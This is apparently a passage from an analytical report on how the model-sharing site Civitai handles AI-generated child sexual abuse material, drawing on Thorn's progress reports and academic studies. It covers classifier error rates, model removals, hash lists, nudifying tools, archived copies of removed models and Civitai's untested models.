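The classifier catches 216 violations and wrongly flags about 200,000 permitted images. A moderator would have to look at roughly 927 flagged images to find one real violation. At 3 million images a day, the queue would grow by about 600,000 daily.

Requiring two signs, a minor and sexual content, has limited benefit. An ordinary landscape is wrongly flagged only if both classifiers err, but a sexual picture of an adult is wrongly flagged if just the one that looks for minors does. If half of the permitted images are sexual pictures of adults, the other half show neither sexual content nor minors, and the two classifiers err independently, the system still wrongly flags about 100,000 images per million. It also catches fewer violations, about 173, because both classifiers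 have to be right. Permitting mature content therefore makes it harder for Civitai to find sexual content involving minors.

These numbers do not describe Civitai's actual system. The 270 per million refers to prompts that Civitai flagged, and the true share of violating images could be higher or lower. Civitai also didn't break its accuracy down by type of error or describe the images it used to measure accuracy. The breakdown matters because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 99.97% of the images in this example. Civitai promised to give Thorn accuracy figures for a new version of its prompt filter in time for the next report, but that report contained the same promise and no figures.

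If moderators review every flagged image, the software must wrongly flag far fewer than one permitted image in five. Civitai can achieve that by flagging only the images its classifiers are most certain about, though it would then miss more violations. To keep false alarms to 3,000 a day out of 3 million images, it would need an error rate of about one in a thousand on permitted images. Civitai tests policies with Moonbounce on a few hundred images, which is too few to establish a rate that low. At that rate, a test on 300 permitted images would show no mistakes about three times in four.

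## Downloadable models: what researchers found and what Civitai did

The main argument about downloadable models is that they can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, and that Civitai's filters and membranes have no effect on a copy running on someone's home computer. If so, deleting abuse images from a training set isn't enough, and a developer also has to leave out either adult sexual content or pictures of children. Metaphysic told Thorn that it separates the two so that its models never learn from both, and Mistral AI said it removes all nudity from its training images. Civitai can't do either, because other people train the models it hosts. It also permits models made for adult sexual content, and a LoRA can add material that the base model's developer left out.

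The argument is about what a model can do, not how often people use it that way. Researchers have more direct evidence about one widely used model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thorn's first progress report on Civitai cites two Stanford papers from 2023. In one, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff confirmed that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can generate CSAM. In the other, Thiel found CSAM in the model's training data. A developer could remove that material from the data, but if the combination argument holds, a model trained on the cleaned data might still be able to generate CSAM.

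Portnoff also writes Thorn's progress reports, so the Stanford research and Thorn's criticism of Civitai are not fully independent. In November 2024, Thorn also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web sites devoted to child sexual abuse.

Thorn concluded that Civitai would have to either remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives or build safeguards into them. Civitai said it had applied its membranes to one series of models and was testing how to extend them to the rest.

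### Studies of adult content and real people

Most research on Civitai's models concerns sexual images of adults or the likenesses of real people. It is still relevant to protecting minors because it shows how Civitai decides what a model is for.

In the fall of 2023, Civitai promised in its rules that people would review new images made with any model "marked as representing" a real person or a minor. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) compared three sites by reading their policies, terms and forum discussions. They found that this review seemed to depend on the uploader's own label, and thought it unlikely that anyone deliberately making synthetic CSAM would volunteer it for moderation. Their criticism applies to models of adults as well as minors. They didn't count how many models escaped review this way.

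Civitai has since begun scanning each model's text and sample images for signs of minors, so it relies less on that label. But the uploader also writes the text and chooses the samples, so someone who wants to hide a model's purpose can leave it out of both.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, the first large study of the site was by Wei and colleagues, who covered 87,000 models and 2 million images. They focused on deepfakes and NSFW content, and found that people who made abusive material often became more prominent on the site. Thorn suggested that Civitai could use tags to help assess models, citing Wei and colleagues' finding that deepfake and NSFW tags tended to occur together. The correlation was weak, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, and neither tag identifies minors. Civitai replied that metadata alone is insufficient for a proper evaluation, which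 seems right.

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", then hand-labeled a second set of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face. They found almost 35,000 models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

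For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and instead judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. They did not set out to measure how many subjects were minors. But Thorn says that offenders have built models of particular children, and Hawkins and colleagues found that training a likeness model can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes. Civitai's May 2025 ban on real people's likenesses therefore also removed a category of model that could put children at risk.

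Ghosh and colleagues studied bounties on Civitai, which are offers to pay others to make content. About 62% of the bounties they collected asked for LoRAs, which the buyer can reuse indefinitely. They found that 48% of all bounties sought NSFW content, based on both the wording of the requests and the example images. They confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes, of which 289 targeted women and 24 were explicit.

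Civitai was supposed to place a notice on requests for a real person's likeness that only work-safe images were allowed. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 explicit requests, a small sample but the cases in which it mattered most. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but such requests still appeared afterward. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure requests involving minors, so their results are evidence about enforcement in general.

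### Studies that concern minors

For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites with 99 keywords taken from the sites' own rules, then used a language model to classify the results from their titles, tags, descriptions and sample content. By May 2026 they had found 23,947 models advertised for a purpose that at least one site prohibited or restricted, including 10,678 on Civitai. These purposes included content involving minors.

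Most of these models do not involve children. About three-quarters involve sex or nudity, much of which Civitai permits, and more than a third involve copyrighted characters or other intellectual property. The researchers labeled 1,105 models, just under 5%, as advertising minors in sexual contexts. That figure covers all eight sites and counts each version or copy of a model separately, so it is not the number of distinct models on Civitai.

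The count's accuracy is also uncertain. In a check of 500 models, human reviewers agreed with 88% of the software's harmful labels. A random sample of that size would contain only about 19 models with the label for minors, too few to show how reliable that label is. The count could also be too low, since it leaves out models whose creators avoided the keywords or concealed the model's purpose. Even so, the count is hard to dismiss, because each of the 1,105 entries was labeled on the basis of its own advertising.

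*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports a much larger but much less useful count of more than 29,000 models, found by searching Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with nonconsensual sexual images and CSAM. The paper acknowledges that a single term doesn't confirm a model's purpose. Some of the terms are everyday words that also describe adults, so the total can't serve as an estimate of how many models people built for abuse.

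### Removing models and blocking their return

Civitai told Thorn that it discovered problematic models through user reports. The form for reporting a model is longer than the one for reporting a picture, and the user must supply evidence that the model made the offending image. This protects creators from careless or malicious complaints. But a user can't lawfully generate CSAM to prove that a model can produce it, so the system works mainly when someone else has already made such an image and left evidence of it.

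Once Civitai confirms a violation, it removes the model and adds the file's hash to an internal list, which blocks anyone from uploading the same file again. In mid-2024, the company checked only new uploads against the list, so copies already on the site could remain. By January 2025, it was checking the whole collection daily.

The table gives the running totals that Civitai reported to Thorn, starting in April 2024.

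| | By January 2025 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User reports about models | 11,048 | 13,156 |
| Models removed because they could produce AI-generated CSAM or other exploitative material | 198 | 282 |
| Removed models restored with safeguards | 15 | 15 |
| Models removed because they were optimized for AI-generated CSAM | 183 | 258 |
| Blocked uploads of such models | not given | 380 |
| Nudifying tools removed | 4 | 19 |

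The two removal counts probably overlap. In January they differed by 15, the number of models Civitai had restored. If most of the 282 are the same models as the 258, Civitai was almost always removing models that someone had tailored to abuse. It was leaving up general models with the same ability, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study that found more than 100,000 Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai. Not all of them derive from version 1.5, but the count of 282 covers only the models Civitai caught and is a poor guide to how many could produce such material.

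Users filed about 47 reports for every model removed. Several people may have reported the same model, and some complaints were presumably unfounded, so the ratio doesn't show that Civitai ignored good evidence.

The 380 blocked uploads are a better sign, because the hash list stopped repeated attempts to re-upload banned models. But the list only recognizes files already on it, so a newly trained model gets through until someone reports it.

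Civitai described its list as internal. Invoke uses a separate list, maintained by Thorn, of models that Thorn has verified as optimized to generate CSAM. Invoke reported no attempts to upload a listed model to its hosted service, while Civitai reported 380. The difference suggests that a large sharing site has more use for such a list, but it is not evidence that Invoke's screening is worse, because the companies used different lists and people go to Civitai specifically to share models. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share hashes of the models they remove, so that each site doesn't have to discover the same file through its own users.

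### Nudifying tools

A nudifying tool is a model or workflow built to make a clothed person in a picture appear naked. In mid-2024, Civitai banned tools advertised as doing this to real images of real people. Thorn objected that the advertising doesn't matter, because a tool presented as suitable for adults or fictional characters also works on pictures of children. It cited a North Carolina child psychiatrist who was sentenced to 40 years in prison for sexually exploiting a minor and using AI to create child pornography.

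By January 2025, Civitai had extended the ban to any tool designed to undress people, in any context, but enforcement fell short. Moderators periodically searched titles and descriptions for signs of a violation, and Thorn criticized the lack of automated detection. Removals rose from 4 to 19 by April, which may reflect more searching, more tools or both.

Invoke told Thorn that it couldn't reliably distinguish a model built for nudifying from one that could be used that way, because it doesn't see how the maker advertised the model. Civitai does see the advertising, which makes its rule easier to enforce, though less so against uploaders who take care to hide a model's purpose. Wang and colleagues found 66 models, across the sites they studied, whose names disguised sensitive words.

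### Copies outside Civitai

404 Media reported that archivists preserved many of the models that Civitai removed. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had taken down but that people could still reach through one separate archive, which published no content rules or takedown procedure. The 997 include every kind of prohibited or restricted model in the study, so most of them probably have no connection with minors.

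The archive grew suddenly on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on mature content. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a migration, possibly prompted by the new rules. Bulk copying seems a better description, since every model they found in the archive came from another site. Creators also kept using Civitai, where the number of new models in the study's categories fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

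Other companies also run models from Civitai. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 models from their collection on two services that generate images for software developers, and 2,302 came from Civitai. Customers of these services don't need a powerful computer, and their requests go through only the checks the service has chosen to run, not Civitai's prompt filters.

In April 2024, the month it joined the child-safety pledge, Civitai announced a private storage feature called Vault. Gorwa and Veale quote its promise that users would "retain access" to a favorite resource even after its deletion from the site. This is useful to an artist whose preferred style is deleted, but it would also let users keep resources removed for child safety unless Civitai made an exception.

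All this limits what Civitai could achieve by putting membranes into downloadable models. People who run a model at home choose which add-ons to load, so they can leave a membrane out. Civitai could make that harder by merging the membrane into the model's weights before offering the file, but the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 was getting more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote. The stronger case for safeguards and removals is that they make abuse less convenient. Someone who can't find a model on a large, searchable site has to know where else to look, and some people won't bother.

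### Testing models before hosting them

Portnoff and Simpson listed several things that Civitai had promised to do with models and had not done by April 2025:

- test new models for the ability to produce CSAM before hosting them, and test the ones already on the site
- add safeguards to downloadable models with that ability, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives
- give each model's listing a section on what its maker had done to prevent sexual harm to children
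- detect and remove nudifying tools consistently.

The most serious gap is that Civitai does not test models, so it has to judge them by their listings or wait for complaints. The company admitted to Thorn that this could delay it in detecting models that violate its rules.

Civitai was considering whether to make creators confirm that they had cleaned their training data. One worry was that publishing the answers might direct offenders to models without safeguards. Thorn pointed out that Civitai could use the answers to decide whether to host a model. Civitai could then keep the answers private, but it would still be relying on the uploader's word.

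Civitai said it did not test models because it receives many different ones, no automated technology for assessing them was available, and it lacked the hardware to test at the necessary scale. It planned to run each new model on an isolated group of graphics processors, give it a fixed set of prompts and scan the resulting pictures with classifiers.

The hardware objection looks weaker for single models than for combinations. Wei and colleagues' 87,000 models had accumulated in roughly 13 months, or about 220 a day. If Civitai made 200 test pictures with each new model, it would generate 44,000 pictures a day, about 1.5% of the 3 million that Maier said users were generating daily. Testing all 87,000 models would take 17.4 million pictures, less than six days of the generator's output. Uploads have probably increased since then, and newer models can need more computing power, but the task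 doesn't look impossible at this scale. Testing every pair of models would be impossible, because there are nearly 3.8 billion pairs.

The US also bans creating CSAM, even for testing, which makes it harder to run any test whose prompts ask for it. Anthropic and Mistral AI both reported assessing all their newly hosted models, but neither offered its own image generator at the time, so their tests would not have produced abuse images.

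Civitai could run a narrower test by asking a model for clothed adults in everyday scenes and counting how often the results looked like children. A classifier that was right 80% of the time would wrongly flag about 40 of 200 pictures from a model that drew only adults, but would flag about 160 from one that drew only children, so its errors would matter less than when it judges a single picture. The test would help find models that make supposed adults look like children, but it would miss general models that draw both adults and children correctly and could sexualize children on request. To exclude those as well, Civitai would have to reject a large share of the models that make the site useful.

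Civitai first told Thorn in 2024 that it hoped to have a beta version of its test system "later this year". Thorn's report for November 2024 to January 2025 and the annual report published in October 2025 give the same forecast. The company therefore missed its first target. The two later reports use nearly identical wording and may both refer to the end of 2025. Thorn's published reports stop before that date, so they don't show whether Civitai ever launched the system.
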